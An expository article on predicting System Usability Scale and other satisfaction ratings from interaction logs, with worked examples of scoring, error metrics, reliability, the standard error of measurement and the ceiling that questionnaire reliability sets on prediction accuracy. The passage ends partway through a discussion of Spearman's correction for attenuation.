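# Predicting user satisfaction ratings from logged behaviour, and the limit set by the questionnaire's own reliability

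## What is predicted, and from what

Predicting user satisfaction from logged behaviour means using a record of what a person did in a piece of software to estimate the rating they would give it. The record is an interaction log, a time-stamped list of events such as clicks, page views and cursor movements. The estimate is a proxy, a computed score that stands in for the user's own rating. Proxies are useful because every session leaves a log, but few users answer a survey.

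In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025), Chen, Malhotra and colleagues asked users of the OpenHands web platform for one to five stars each time its AI agent finished a piece of work. OpenHands is an open-source agent that writes and repairs software. The researchers logged more than 36,000 sessions and obtained ratings for 1,747, about 5%. In a laboratory, researchers can give every participant a questionnaire, but the work is slow. John Brooke recalls in *SUS: A Retrospective* (2013) that his laboratory at the computer maker Digital Equipment typically tested six people a day in the 1980s.

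Using a proxy still requires collecting some ratings. The program needs examples of logs paired with ratings, and checking its estimates requires real ratings to compare them with.

### The System Usability Scale

Most research on predicting questionnaire scores tries to predict the System Usability Scale (SUS), in which users rate ten statements about how easy a system is to use from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Brooke gave the scale to colleagues in 1986 and published it in *SUS: A "quick and dirty" usability scale* (Brooke, 1996). He thought his participants would probably abandon a form with more than 25 questions after spending between 20 minutes and an hour on tasks without any help.

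Brooke started with 50 statements and narrowed them to ten. Twenty colleagues, from secretaries to systems programmers, used all 50 to rate two programs, one very easy and the other almost impossible even for experts. Brooke kept statements that drew the most extreme answers and had correlations with one another of 0.7 to 0.9 in size. The odd-numbered statements are positive and the even-numbered ones negative, which is meant to stop people ticking down one column without reading. *The System Usability Scale* (Lewis, 2018) cites a survey in which the scale made up 43% of the questionnaires that industrial researchers gave out at the end of usability studies. *Avenir-UX* (2026) uses it to compare a simulated user's judgements with those of people.

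The scoring has to undo the alternation. For an odd-numbered statement, subtract 1 from the answer. For an even-numbered one, subtract the answer from 5. Each statement then contributes between 0 and 4 points, with 4 always the favourable end. Add the ten contributions and multiply by 2.5. Here is an invented respondent, Ana, who has just used a library's booking site:

| Statement (shortened) | Ana's answer | Contribution |
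|---|---|---|
| 1. Would like to use it often | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 2. Needlessly complex | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 3. Easy to use | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 4. Would need technical help | 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| 5. Functions fit together well | 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| 6. Too inconsistent | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it fast | 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| 8. Cumbersome | 3 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| 9. Felt confident using it | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
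| 10. Had a lot to learn first | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |

The contributions add up to 30, and 30 × 2.5 gives a SUS score of 75. (Had Ana left a line blank, the rule is to fill in the middle answer, 3.)

The range from 0 to 100 has no scientific basis. Brooke calls it a marketing strategy, because managers at Digital Equipment understood a scale from 0 to 100 more easily than one from 10 to 50. As a result, people misread the score as a percentage. The average across several hundred studies is about 68, so a product with a mean of 75 is doing fairly well compared with others, but it is not "75% usable".

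Ana's score can change only in steps of 2.5. If she had hesitated over four of the statements and ticked the next less favourable box each time, she would have scored 65, even though the booking site was the same. Much of what follows is about this kind of variation.

### Other ratings, and task success

A satisfaction rating can be a single item, like the row of stars in the OpenHands prompt or the one most people see after a taxi ride or an online purchase. It takes one click, but it is coarser than the ten-item SUS: one star is a quarter of the whole range, while one box on one SUS statement is a fortieth. When a respondent answers ten related questions, some errors raise the total and others lower it, so they partly cancel. Lewis therefore treats summed scales as more reliable than single items. The SUS also covers a system as a whole, whereas the OpenHands rating covers the piece of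 work the agent has just finished.

Neither measures whether the user succeeded. The international usability standard, ISO 9241-11, which came out of a working group that Brooke chaired, splits usability into effectiveness (can people complete their tasks?), efficiency (how much time and effort does it take?) and satisfaction. Online shops tend to count completed purchases and sign-ups, which relate to effectiveness. Speicher, Both and Gaedke (2014), in *Ensuring Web Interface Quality through Usability-Based Split Testing*, point out that a shopper may complete a checkout by accident because a button has the wrong label. The session then looks like a success in the log, even though the shopper may be furious. People can also enjoy a system and get nothing done with it. Brooke reports only a modest correlation between SUS scores and task performance, which does not surprise him because the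 SUS was meant to capture opinion. A company that counts completed tasks therefore still lacks a satisfaction rating.

### From log to features

What does a log contain? Torres Molina (2024), in *Utilizing Machine Learning Methods for Usability Evaluation in Learning Management Systems*, had students at Virginia Tech take a quiz, post to a forum and upload an assignment in Moodle, a widely used platform for online courses, and then fill in the SUS. Moodle's database stores each event with a time, a component (the part of the site), an action and a target. An invented fragment in that format might run:

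| Time | Component | Action | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | quiz | viewed | course module |
| 10:02:19 | quiz | started | attempt |
| 10:02:20 | quiz | viewed | attempt |
| 10:03:47 | quiz | viewed | attempt |
| 10:05:02 | quiz | viewed | attempt summary |
| 10:05:10 | quiz | submitted | attempt |

A prediction program needs the same short list of numbers, called features, for every student, but the number of raw rows varies from student to student. Torres Molina found the rows where a task started and ended. The time between them is the time on task, here 171 seconds. The number of rows from start to end, here five, served as the click count, so "clicks" in this study means events that Moodle recorded, not mouse presses. Each student has six features, a time and a count for each of three tasks.

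Cursor features need a finer log that records the cursor's position many times a second. Suppose the cursor moves from (100, 100) to (400, 500) and then to (400, 200). The first leg is √(300² + 400²) = 500 pixels long and the second is 300, so the cursor travels 800 pixels but ends only 316 from where it began. Speicher and colleagues built a tool that records 27 such features, including the length of the cursor's trail, its speed, the time it spends over each part of a page and how many times the user reverses the direction of scrolling.

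Errors are harder to measure because software seldom records that a user has made a mistake. The researcher has to pick an event that usually follows one. In *A Semi-Automated Usability Evaluation Framework for Interactive Image Segmentation Systems*, Amrehn, Steidl and colleagues (2019) had participants outline objects in pictures on a tablet and counted how often they pressed the undo button.

Each of these choices depends on a guess about what the behaviour means, and the guess can be wrong. A student who spends ten minutes on a quiz may be confused, or may have been away from the screen for eight of them. Torres Molina set a limit of 40 minutes for the whole study and excluded the 11 students who went over it, reasoning that they had not worked straight through as instructed. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a company with a live product doesn't instruct its users to work without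 a break.

### Fitting a predictor and testing it on other people

Each person has a list of features and a rating, called the target. A learning program searches for a rule that turns the features into a number close to the target. The rule may be a weighted sum of the features, or it may average the numbers produced by many branching series of yes-or-no questions. The researcher then applies the rule to people whose ratings were not used to fit it and compares the predictions with their actual ratings.

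The last step, held-out testing, is indispensable. Amrehn and colleagues computed 216 features from their logs but had only 31 completed questionnaires. With about seven times as many features as ratings, a flexible enough program can reproduce all 31 ratings by coincidence and still fail to predict a new one. They therefore set aside a fifth of the records for testing. Torres Molina, with 70 students, used three-fold cross-validation, which divides the students into three groups, fits the program on two and tests it on the third, and repeats this until each group has been used for testing.

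A predictor's measured accuracy can depend on which records are held out for testing. Amrehn and colleagues split their records at random, but the 31 questionnaires came from only 11 people, most of whom had tried three versions of the software. The same person's habits with the tablet and with the questionnaire can therefore appear in both the training and test data, which may make the predictor look more accurate than it is. Speicher and colleagues set a harder test by fitting their rules on visitors to one version of a search page and trying them on visitors to a redesigned version.

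Three numbers commonly summarise how well the predictions did. Take five invented users:

| User | SUS score | Predicted | Miss | Miss squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 | −10 | 100 |
| B | 60 | 70 | −10 | 100 |
| C | 70 | 65 | 5 | 25 |
| D | 80 | 75 | 5 | 25 |
| E | 90 | 80 | 10 | 100 |

The root mean square error (RMSE) is the typical size of a miss in SUS points. The squared misses add up to 350, their mean is 70, and the square root of 70 is about 8.4. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones.

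R² compares the predictor's squared error with the squared error from ignoring the log and guessing the average score, here 70, for everyone. Guessing the average gives a total squared error of 1,000 and the predictor gives 350, so R² is 1 − 350/1,000 = 0.65. The predictor has removed 65% of the squared error. A perfect predictor has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average has an R² of 0. On held-out people, R² can fall below zero.

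The correlation, r, measures how closely predictions and scores rise and fall together along a straight line, from −1 to 1. The calculation starts with a product for each user: the user's score minus the average score, times the user's prediction minus the average prediction. These products add up to 450. Dividing that sum by √(1,000 × 250), where 1,000 and 250 are the sums of squared differences from the average for the scores and the predictions, gives r = 0.90.

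The correlation of 0.90 and the R² of 0.65 measure different things. Adding 10 points to every prediction leaves the correlation at 0.90, but raises the RMSE to 13.0 and lowers R² to 0.15. Correlation does not detect predictions that are uniformly too high or too bunched together. These five are too bunched together, which is why their R² is lower than the square of the correlation, 0.81.

An RMSE means little unless we know how much the scores vary. The SUS scores of Torres Molina's students had a standard deviation of 15.1 points, so predicting the average score for every student, without using the log, would have given an RMSE of about 15. Any predictor for that group has to be judged against this figure.

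### The error inside the rating

So far the SUS score has served as the right answer. But Ana's 75 might have been a 70 on another afternoon. Classical test theory, the oldest and still the commonest account of measurement in psychology, deals with this by splitting the score in two:

observed score = true score + error

Petersen (2024), in the textbook chapter *Reliability*, introduces the idea with the example of weighing a rock several times. The readings differ slightly, and if the rock has not changed, the differences come from the weighing. Similarly, Ana's true score is the average she would give if she could answer the questionnaire endlessly under the same conditions, with no memory of her earlier answers. The error is the difference between today's score and that average, and it can come from a misread statement, a passing mood, or a random choice between two boxes.

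The theory assumes that errors average out to zero, that they are unrelated to people's true scores, and that the error on one occasion is unrelated to the error on the next. Petersen warns that each assumption is probably false in many situations. Where they hold roughly, the variance of the observed scores (the average squared distance from their mean) is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the first part as a share of the whole:

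reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

The five users above have an observed variance of 200. If 50 of that were error, the reliability would be 150/200, or 0.75. The same amount of error would lower the reliability to 50/100, or 0.5, among users who agreed more closely about the product and had a true variance of only 50.

The term "true score" is slightly misleading, because the score includes any bias that repeats. If Ana is polite and always rates software a little too kindly, that kindness is part of her true score. Reliability concerns only the part of a rating that varies between repetitions, so a questionnaire can be highly reliable and still produce inaccurate ratings of the software.

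User E scored 90 on the questionnaire, while the proxy gave 80. If E's true score was 84, the proxy was 4 points too low and the questionnaire 6 points too high. A better log might have removed the proxy's error, but a record of E's clicks will not normally contain the questionnaire's error. Nobody can observe this split for a single person, because the true score can't be measured directly, but the questionnaire's reliability gives the size of its error across a group.

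Amrehn and colleagues describe their average prediction error of 8.9% as "close to the expected precision" of the questionnaires. The precision they cite is a set of confidence intervals for group averages, taken from a second questionnaire. Such intervals narrow as more people take part, but their program predicted individual scores, and the error in one person's score does not shrink when other people answer. Their comparison therefore does not show how much of the prediction error comes from the questionnaire's own error.

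## How reliable a SUS score is

Nobody can observe a true score, so researchers estimate reliability indirectly. One way is to check how well people's answers to the ten SUS statements agree with one another in a single sitting. The other is to give the questionnaire to the same people twice and compare the scores. Most published figures for the SUS come from the first method, which needs no second session. The two methods count different things as error, so a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other.

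### Coefficient alpha

The standard single-sitting estimate is coefficient alpha, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach introduced in 1951. Schrepp (2020), in *On the Usage of Cronbach's Alpha to Measure Reliability of UX Scales*, explains the problem it addresses. In theory, reliability is the correlation between a questionnaire and a parallel one, meaning a second questionnaire with the same true scores and the same spread of observed scores. In practice nobody has a parallel questionnaire. Alpha gets round this by treating the statements as small repeated measurements of one opinion. Its standardised form is

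alpha = n × r̄ / (1 + (n − 1) × r̄)

where n is the number of statements and r̄ is the average correlation between pairs of them, after the scoring has turned the negative statements round.

The formula comes from adding up variances. Suppose each of the ten answers has a variance of 1 and every pair correlates at 0.5. The answers' own variances add up to 10, and the 45 pairs, each counted twice, add 2 × 45 × 0.5 = 45, so the variance of the sum is 55. If the answers correlate only because they all reflect one opinion, that opinion accounts for 10 × 10 × 0.5 = 50 of the 55. The other 5 comes from things specific to each answer, such as a misread word or an arbitrary choice between two boxes. Alpha is the opinion's share of the variance, 50/55, or 0.91.

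The real SUS is close to this example. Lewis reports that Bangor, Kortum and Miller (2008) analysed 2,324 completed forms and found correlations of 0.34 to 0.69 between statements and an alpha of 0.91.

Adding statements to a questionnaire raises alpha even when the new statements are no better than the old ones. In Schrepp's example, the average correlation between statements stays at 0.2, yet alpha is 0.56 with five statements, 0.71 with ten and 0.83 with twenty. The longer questionnaire is more reliable, because slips average out over more answers, but an alpha of 0.83 can still come from twenty weakly related statements. The same arithmetic explains why the SUS's alpha stays high when one statement is removed. Lewis reports that in 9,156 completed forms, leaving out any one of the ten statements still gave an alpha of 0.90 or 0.91.

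A high alpha does not prove that a questionnaire measures a single thing, although people often assume it does. Schrepp imagines ten statements in two groups of five, with strong correlations within each group and weak ones across groups. For example, if the correlations were 0.7 within groups and 0.16 across them, the average correlation would be 0.4 and alpha would be 0.87, even though the questionnaire measures two things.

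Alpha also depends on the product being rated. Schrepp compared two sets of answers to the four "dependability" items of another questionnaire, the User Experience Questionnaire. Alpha was 0.78 among 151 people rating a washing machine and 0.64 among 720 people rating a social network. One item is about whether the product is secure, and security in a social network also covers what happens to users' data, so answers to that item agreed less well with answers to the others. A shift in one item affects alpha less when a questionnaire has more items, as the SUS does.

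Small samples make alpha unstable too. Schrepp drew 200 random samples of 20 people from a set of 240 who had answered a four-item scale. Alpha was 0.81 for the full set but ranged from 0.28 to 0.95 across the samples. A usability test with 20 participants can therefore produce a very low or very high alpha by chance.

Many papers cite 0.7 as the lowest acceptable reliability and credit a 1978 textbook by Jum Nunnally, but according to Schrepp, Nunnally tied the required level to the importance of the decision. Schrepp is not worried by moderate values, because design teams use group averages, which stay fairly stable even when individual scores are noisy. That reasoning suits design teams, but a predictor learns from individual scores, so it doesn't benefit from the stability of averages.

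### What single-sitting studies have found

Lewis's review lists ten alphas for the standard English version from studies published since 2008. They average about 0.91 and range from 0.83, in Berkman and Karahoca's study of 151 people, to 0.97, in Finstad's study of 558. Lewis and Sauro (2009) found 0.92 with 324 forms, Kortum and Sorber found 0.88 with 3,575 ratings of phone and tablet apps, and the collection of 9,156 forms gave 0.91. These are good values for agreement within a single sitting, and several come from samples far too large for the results to be luck.

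These reliability estimates may be too high for a single product. Bangor and colleagues pooled forms from more than 200 studies, and the 9,156 forms came from 112. Some of those products were much better than others, so the true scores probably varied more than they do among users of one product. With the same amount of error, that wider spread raises reliability. For example, if pooled scores had a standard deviation of 20 and a reliability of 0.91, the error variance would be 9% of 400, or 36. Torres Molina's students all rated the same platform, and their scores had a standard deviation of 15.14, a variance of 229. With the same error variance, their reliability would be 1 − 36/229, or 0.84. It would be 0.91 only if the error variance shrank in proportion to the total variance.

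Translations of the SUS tend to have lower reliability, averaging about 0.81 according to Lewis. *Spanish Version of the System Usability Scale* reports 0.812 for 88 users, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.748 to 0.866. In *Swedish Version of the System Usability Scale*, Åvik Persson, Castor and colleagues (2025) found 0.852 in 81 forms from 62 parents, who had used a tablet app to stay in touch with hospital staff after their child went home.

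The low alpha may reflect how much the parents liked the app rather than a problem with the Swedish wording. Their mean score was 84, and 77% of the answers to statement 8 ("cumbersome") and statement 10 ("had a lot to learn first") were the most favourable available. When most people tick the same box, little variation is left for the statements to share, and alpha can fall even if each parent answers as carefully as any English-speaking respondent.

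### Negative statements and careless answers

SUS statements alternate between positive and negative, so someone who ticks the same column for all ten gets a score of exactly 50, whichever column they choose. Each pair of positive and negative statements contributes 4 points, so the five pairs make 20, and 20 × 2.5 is 50. A user who likes the system and ticks "strongly agree" ten times therefore gets the same score as someone who ticks the middle box ten times.

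A more common mistake is to forget, on one statement, that positive and negative statements alternate. Ana strongly disagreed that she would need technical help, which earned 4 points. If she had misread that statement as praise and strongly agreed, she would have earned none, and her score would have dropped from 75 to 65. Lewis cites an estimate by Sauro and Lewis (2011) that about 17% of completed standard forms contain mistakes of this kind. Researchers make scoring errors too. In three of the 27 SUS data sets donated to Sauro and Lewis, they had failed to reverse negative statements, an error that would turn Ana's 75 into a 50.

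Such mistakes make answers to the positive and negative statements less consistent, which lowers alpha. Sauro and Lewis tried to prevent them by rewriting the even-numbered statements in positive form. They gave one version or the other to 213 people rating seven websites. Alpha was 0.96 for the all-positive version and 0.92 for the standard one, and the mean scores, 49.3 and 52.2, did not differ significantly. Two later studies of the all-positive version, with about 400 people each, found alphas of 0.94 and 0.91. Lewis suggests that teams that haven't already used the standard version should consider the all-positive one.

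However, part of the rise in alpha from 0.92 to 0.96 could come from careless answers, which are harder to detect on the all-positive form. If someone ticks one column without reading, their answers look inconsistent on the standard form but perfectly consistent on the all-positive one.

Careless answers can make a small data set very unreliable. In a 2026 study with 28 responses, alpha rose from 0.11 to 0.57 after the researchers screened out careless answers. By the standardised formula, the average correlation between statements rose from about 0.01 to about 0.12, so the statements were only weakly correlated even after screening. Alpha can also swing by chance in samples this small. And if a screen removes people who contradict themselves, alpha will rise whether or not those people were careless.

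### One opinion or two?

The alternating wording also led to a long dispute about what the SUS measures. In 2009 Lewis and Sauro applied factor analysis, which identifies groups of statements whose answers vary together, to their own data and those of Bangor and colleagues. In both datasets, statements 4 and 10, on needing help and having a lot to learn, formed a group of their own. A separate Italian study found the same pattern. Lewis and Sauro named the pair "Learnable" and the other eight "Usable", and practitioners began to report a separate score for each.

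Later studies kept failing to find separate usability and learnability factors. In *Revisiting the Factor Structure of the System Usability Scale*, Lewis and Sauro (2017) used the 9,156 forms to compare three models on an index where 0.90 or more indicates a good fit. A single factor scored 0.80, their own division into usability and learnability scored 0.84, and a division into positive and negative statements scored 0.96, although even the last model narrowly missed the usual standard on a second index. Lewis and Sauro concluded that the SUS does have two dimensions, "but not in any interesting or useful way", and advised researchers to stop reporting the usability and learnability subscales and treat the SUS as one score.

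The same 9,156 forms have an alpha of 0.91, so these real data combine a high alpha with two distinct groups, as Schrepp's imaginary questionnaire did. Some of the agreement that alpha measures may come from how people react to negative sentences rather than to the software. If a person reacts the same way every time, that reaction is part of their true score, like Ana's politeness, and a retest would not remove it.

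### Asking the same people twice

Suppose Ana has slept badly and ticks the next less favourable box on all ten statements. Her score falls by 25 points, to 50, but her answers agree with one another as well as before. If many respondents' moods shift all ten answers together like this, the correlations between statements go up, and so does alpha. Alpha therefore includes the effect of a passing mood in reliable variance, although that effect is error by the definition of a true score.

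Schrepp and Lewis both describe alpha as a lower bound on reliability, but this depends on the errors in different answers being unrelated. A respondent's bad night produces related errors across all ten answers, and alpha can then exceed the agreement between one week's scores and the next.

A retest directly measures how closely people's scores agree on two occasions. Researchers usually summarise this agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when each person gets the same score both times. The absolute-agreement version also drops if everyone's score rises by 10 points, a change that would not affect an ordinary correlation.

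Health researchers, who depend on questionnaires to follow patients, routinely check retest reliability by giving the same questionnaire twice to people whose condition hasn't changed much. For *Adaptation of the Upper Limb Functional Index (ULFI) to a Polish version*, 112 patients in stable condition answered a questionnaire about arm problems twice within 48 to 72 hours. For *Measurement properties of the USER-Participation Restriction subscale and PROMIS® Ability to Participate*, the researchers also asked people at the second session whether anything had changed, and kept only the answers of those who reported little or no change. Both studies used 0.70 as the lowest acceptable retest reliability.

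The test-retest routine is harder to apply to software. If people keep using the product between the two sessions, their opinion may really change, and Lewis notes that SUS scores vary strongly with how much experience someone has. If they stop using it, the second score comes from memory. *Validity of Three Discount Methods for Measuring Perceived Usability* identifies the delay between use and rating as the main possible flaw in retrospective ratings. If the interval is very short, people may remember their answers and repeat them.

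Perhaps for these reasons, there is little retest evidence for the SUS. All ten reliability figures in Lewis's table are alphas. Cairns (2013) discusses two other questionnaires whose developers also checked internal consistency but never looked at whether scores repeat over time. In the Swedish study, 20 of the parents answered the SUS twice, the second time after more than a month with the tablet. Åvik Persson and colleagues included the second set of answers when they calculated alpha, but reported no retest coefficient. A coefficient from 20 people would have been a rough estimate anyway, and by the second time the parents knew the app much better.

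The register Onderzoek met Mensen lists a plan by Dutch researchers to have patients and therapists who had used a rehabilitation device or health app at least four times fill in a Dutch SUS twice, two to three weeks apart. The resulting article, *Translation and validation of the System Usability Scale to a Dutch version* (2022), concludes that the questionnaire is reliable and valid for rehabilitation technology and health apps. This finding concerns one translation in one field, so a reliability coefficient from it may not hold for, say, American students rating a course website.

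Schrepp (2024) studies "response instability", which is how often a person answers the same item differently when asked again. Unlike retest reliability, which is used to judge a questionnaire by the stability of its scores, response instability describes how individual answers shift with time or context. Schrepp considers the classical idea of reliability a poor fit for user-experience scales because, as his earlier paper argues, the theory was developed around lasting personal traits such as intelligence, while a usability questionnaire records an opinion about a product.

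So 0.91 is a well-supported figure for agreement within one sitting, while any general retest value for the SUS is still an assumption.

### The error in SUS points

Reliability has no units, which makes it hard to picture. The standard error of measurement (SEM) converts it into points on the scale. If reliability is the share of the observed variance that belongs to true scores, then the error has the rest:

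error variance = SD² × (1 − reliability)

Taking the square root gives the typical size of the error in one person's score:

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

For Torres Molina's students, with a reliability of 0.91, the SEM is 15.14 × √(1 − 0.91), or about 4.5 points. If errors follow a bell curve, 95% of them fall within 1.96 SEMs of zero, or about 9 points either way. If Ana were one of these students, her score of 75 would be compatible with a true score anywhere from 66 to 84. Lewis reproduces a scale that converts average SUS scores into school grades, on which a product averaging 66 gets a C and one averaging 84 gets an A.

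Detecting a change in one person takes a bigger difference, because both scores contain error. The two error variances add up, so the typical error in the difference is √2 times the SEM, or 6.4 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 12.6, the smallest detectable change. Since SUS scores move in steps of 2.5, a change of 12.5 is just too small, and the next possible change is 15. Ana's answers would have to shift by a total of six boxes in the same direction before we could be reasonably confident that her opinion had changed.

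These figures get worse quickly as reliability falls. The table keeps the standard deviation at 15.14.

| Reliability | Where the value comes from | SEM | 95% band | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | highest alpha in Lewis's table | 2.6 | ±5.1 | 7.3 |
| 0.91 | average alpha | 4.5 | ±8.9 | 12.6 |
| 0.83 | lowest alpha | 6.2 | ±12.2 | 17.3 |
| 0.70 | usual minimum for a retest | 8.3 | ±16.3 | 23.0 |

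The last row is hypothetical for the SUS, but it shows why the missing retest studies matter. A questionnaire can meet the health researchers' minimum and still have nearly twice the error that an alpha of 0.91 implies. If the SUS did, Ana's 75 could reflect a true score anywhere from 59 to 91.

Using a single SEM for everyone is also a simplification. SUS scores can't exceed 100, so someone with a true score of 97 can't have an error of +9, and errors near the top of the scale must be smaller or lopsided. Many of the Swedish parents, whose average was 84, scored close to the top.

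Cronbach came to prefer the standard error of measurement (SEM) to his own coefficient. In a 2004 article that Schrepp quotes, he called it the most important single thing to report about an instrument. Many authors also use SEM for the standard error of the mean, which is SD/√N, where N is the number of people. It measures how far a group's average might lie from the average of everyone who could have taken part. For Torres Molina's 70 students, it is 15.14/√70, or 1.8 points. With 7,000 students it would fall to 0.18, while the standard error of measurement would remain at 4.5.

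The Swedish study mixed up the two. Åvik Persson and colleagues applied the correct formula and reported a SEM of 5.05 points, but described it as indicating change at group level. They also gave it a 95% interval from −4.84 to 14.95, although a typical error cannot be negative. The interval seems to be 5.05 ± 1.96 × 5.05, a band that belongs around one parent's score. On the ordinary reading, one parent's score has a margin of about ±10 points, and it has to change by more than 14 points for the change to count as detectable.

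Group averages allow much finer comparisons than individual scores, which is Schrepp's point about design teams. The study of the USER-Participation and PROMIS questionnaires divides the smallest detectable change for one person by √N to get the figure for a group. If the same 70 students answered again, a shift of 1.5 points (12.6/√70) in their average would be larger than measurement error alone usually produces.

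### Two statements instead of ten

The SUS's ten statements are too many for a pop-up window, so some companies use the UMUX-LITE, which has two. Users rate how well the system's capabilities meet their requirements and how easy it is to use. Lewis reports that UMUX-LITE scores correlated with SUS scores at 0.81 in a study of 389 people and at 0.74 in one of 618. The two questionnaires overlap a great deal, although people who answer both in one sitting are in the same mood for both, which raises the correlation.

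The formula for alpha gives a rough idea of how much reliability a shorter questionnaire loses. Two statements that correlate at 0.5, like a typical pair from the SUS, have an alpha of 2 × 0.5/1.5, or 0.67. They would have to correlate at 0.83 to match the 0.91 of the full SUS. The UMUX-LITE may well do better than 0.67, because the designers of a two-item questionnaire can choose items that correlate more strongly than an average pair. But if a respondent slips on one item, only one other answer can offset the error, compared with nine in the SUS. On a scale with the students' standard deviation of 15.14, a reliability of 0.67 means a SEM of 8.7 points, almost double that of the ten-item form.

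## How reliability limits prediction

The standard error of measurement (SEM) is also the smallest RMSE that a proxy can normally reach when researchers compare it with questionnaire scores. A program that predicted the true score of each of Torres Molina's 70 students exactly would still have an RMSE of about 4.5 points against their SUS scores, because slips and passing moods also affect those scores. This assumes that the proxy is uncorrelated with the measurement error, which is false in some ordinary situations.

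### Deriving the ceiling

Let X be a person's observed score, T the true score, e the error and P the proxy, so that X = T + e. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their differences from their means. Covariances add up, so

cov(P, X) = cov(P, T) + cov(P, e)

If the proxy is uncorrelated with the error, the last term is zero and cov(P, X) equals cov(P, T). A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations:

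r(P, X) = cov(P, T) / (SD(P) × SD(X))

Multiplying the top and bottom by SD(T) gives

r(P, X) = r(P, T) × SD(T) / SD(X)

Reliability is the variance of T divided by the variance of X, so SD(T)/SD(X) is its square root:

r(P, X) = r(P, T) × √reliability

No correlation can exceed 1, so the proxy's correlation with observed scores is at most the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. Petersen's chapter *Reliability* calls this square root the index of reliability, because it is also the correlation between a questionnaire's observed scores and the true scores.

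The limit on RMSE comes from splitting each miss into two parts, X − P = (T − P) + e. Squaring both sides and averaging over people produces a cross term, the average of 2(T − P)e. It is zero, because neither T nor P is correlated with e and the errors average out to zero. That leaves

RMSE² = average of (T − P)² + SEM²

A better proxy can reduce the first term to zero but doesn't affect the second, so the RMSE is at least the SEM. Since R² is 1 − RMSE²/SD(X)², it is at most 1 − SEM²/SD(X)², which is the reliability.

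A made-up numerical example illustrates the limits. Four people each complete the SUS twice, and each score is 5 points above or below the person's true score. These errors are unrelated to the true scores.

| Person | True score | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 60 | 55 | 55 |
| Carla | 60 | 65 | 65 |
| Dan | 80 | 75 | 85 |
| Eva | 80 | 85 | 75 |

The true scores have a variance of 100 and the first answers a variance of 125, so the reliability is 100/125 = 0.8. A perfect proxy would predict the true scores, which are 60, 60, 80 and 80. Each prediction would differ from the first answer by 5 points. The RMSE would therefore be 5, the R² would be 1 − 25/125 = 0.8, and the correlation would be √0.8, or 0.89.

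The RMSE formula also separates the questionnaire's error from the proxy's. Suppose a proxy has an RMSE of 10 SUS points and the SEM is 4.5. The questionnaire's error then contributes only 4.5², or about 20, of the mean squared error of 100. The other 80 comes from the proxy, whose typical distance from the true scores is √80, or about 8.9 points. With a reliability of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 15, however, the SEM would be 8.2 and the questionnaire would account for about two thirds of the squared error, so the same RMSE would indicate a better proxy.

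### Three benchmarks

The simplest benchmark is guessing the group's average for everyone, which has an R² of 0 and an RMSE equal to the standard deviation of the scores. (It has no correlation, because the guesses don't vary.)

Asking the same people again is a more demanding benchmark. If their opinions haven't changed and the new errors are unrelated to the old ones, the correlation between the two sets of answers equals the questionnaire's reliability. The typical difference between the answers, measured as RMSE, is √2 times the standard error of measurement (SEM). In the example, the two sets of answers correlate at 0.8 and differ by 0, 0, 10 and 10 points, so the RMSE is √50, or about 7.1 points.

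The highest of the three benchmarks is the ceiling. The table compares all three for scores with a standard deviation of 15, and its first column is also the highest possible R².

| Reliability | Correlation, asking again | Correlation, perfect proxy | RMSE, guessing the mean | RMSE, asking again | RMSE, perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 10.6 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 15.0 | 11.6 | 8.2 |
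| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 15.0 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 15.0 | 6.4 | 4.5 |

At a reliability of 0.50, a person's earlier answer predicts the new one no better than the group average does. A forecaster can improve on this by moving each earlier answer part of the way towards the average, since an extreme score probably contains an error in the same direction. The best adjustment lowers the RMSE from 15.0 to 13.0, still well above the perfect proxy's 10.6.

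A program can predict a user's rating better than the user's own previous rating does. Hill, Stead and colleagues (1995) explained why in *Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use*. Predicting one rating from another involves noise in both, while a predictor that matched the user's true opinion would face noise only in the rating being predicted. Even a program trained on noisy ratings can have this advantage, because a rule fitted to thousands of people's ratings can't reproduce each person's separate errors, so much of the error averages out.

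Hill and colleagues ran a film recommendation service by email from the research company Bellcore. It held about 55,000 ratings from 291 people, on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers asked 100 early users to rate the same films again six weeks after the first ratings, and 22 replied. They dropped three replies that matched the originals perfectly and were evidently copies. For the other 19 people, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.83, which puts the ceiling on a prediction's correlation with the ratings at √0.83, or 0.91. The researchers' program, which predicted a viewer's ratings from those of people with similar taste, had a correlation of 0.62 on ratings that were not used to build it. For the ratings of two well-known film critics, the correlation was 0.22.

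The program accounted for 38% of the variance in ratings (0.62²), and 17% was noise (1 − 0.83). The remaining 45% was stable opinion that the program had missed, so Hill and colleagues were right to see room for substantial improvement. The reliability of 0.83 is a rough estimate, though, because it comes from 19 volunteers, who may have been more careful than the 78 people who didn't reply.

If a proxy correlates with the questionnaire as strongly as a repeat of the questionnaire does, it tracks true scores as closely as the questionnaire does. With a reliability of 0.70, the questionnaire's scores correlate with the true scores at √0.70, or 0.84. A proxy that correlates with the questionnaire at 0.70 correlates with the true scores at 0.70/0.84, which is also 0.84. A proxy that correlated more strongly with the questionnaire would be a better measure than the questionnaire itself, at least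 for ranking people.

### Spearman's correction for attenuation

That last calculation is a correction for attenuation, the weakening of a correlation by measurement error. Psychologists have known about the effect for more than a century, and Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions*, credit Charles Spearman with describing it in 1910. The correction turns the ceiling formula round:

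r(P, T) = r(P, X) / √reliability

Applied to the film service, it gives 0.62/0.91, so the program's predictions would correlate at about 0.68 with viewers' true opinions. A fuller version also divides by the square root of the proxy's own reliability:

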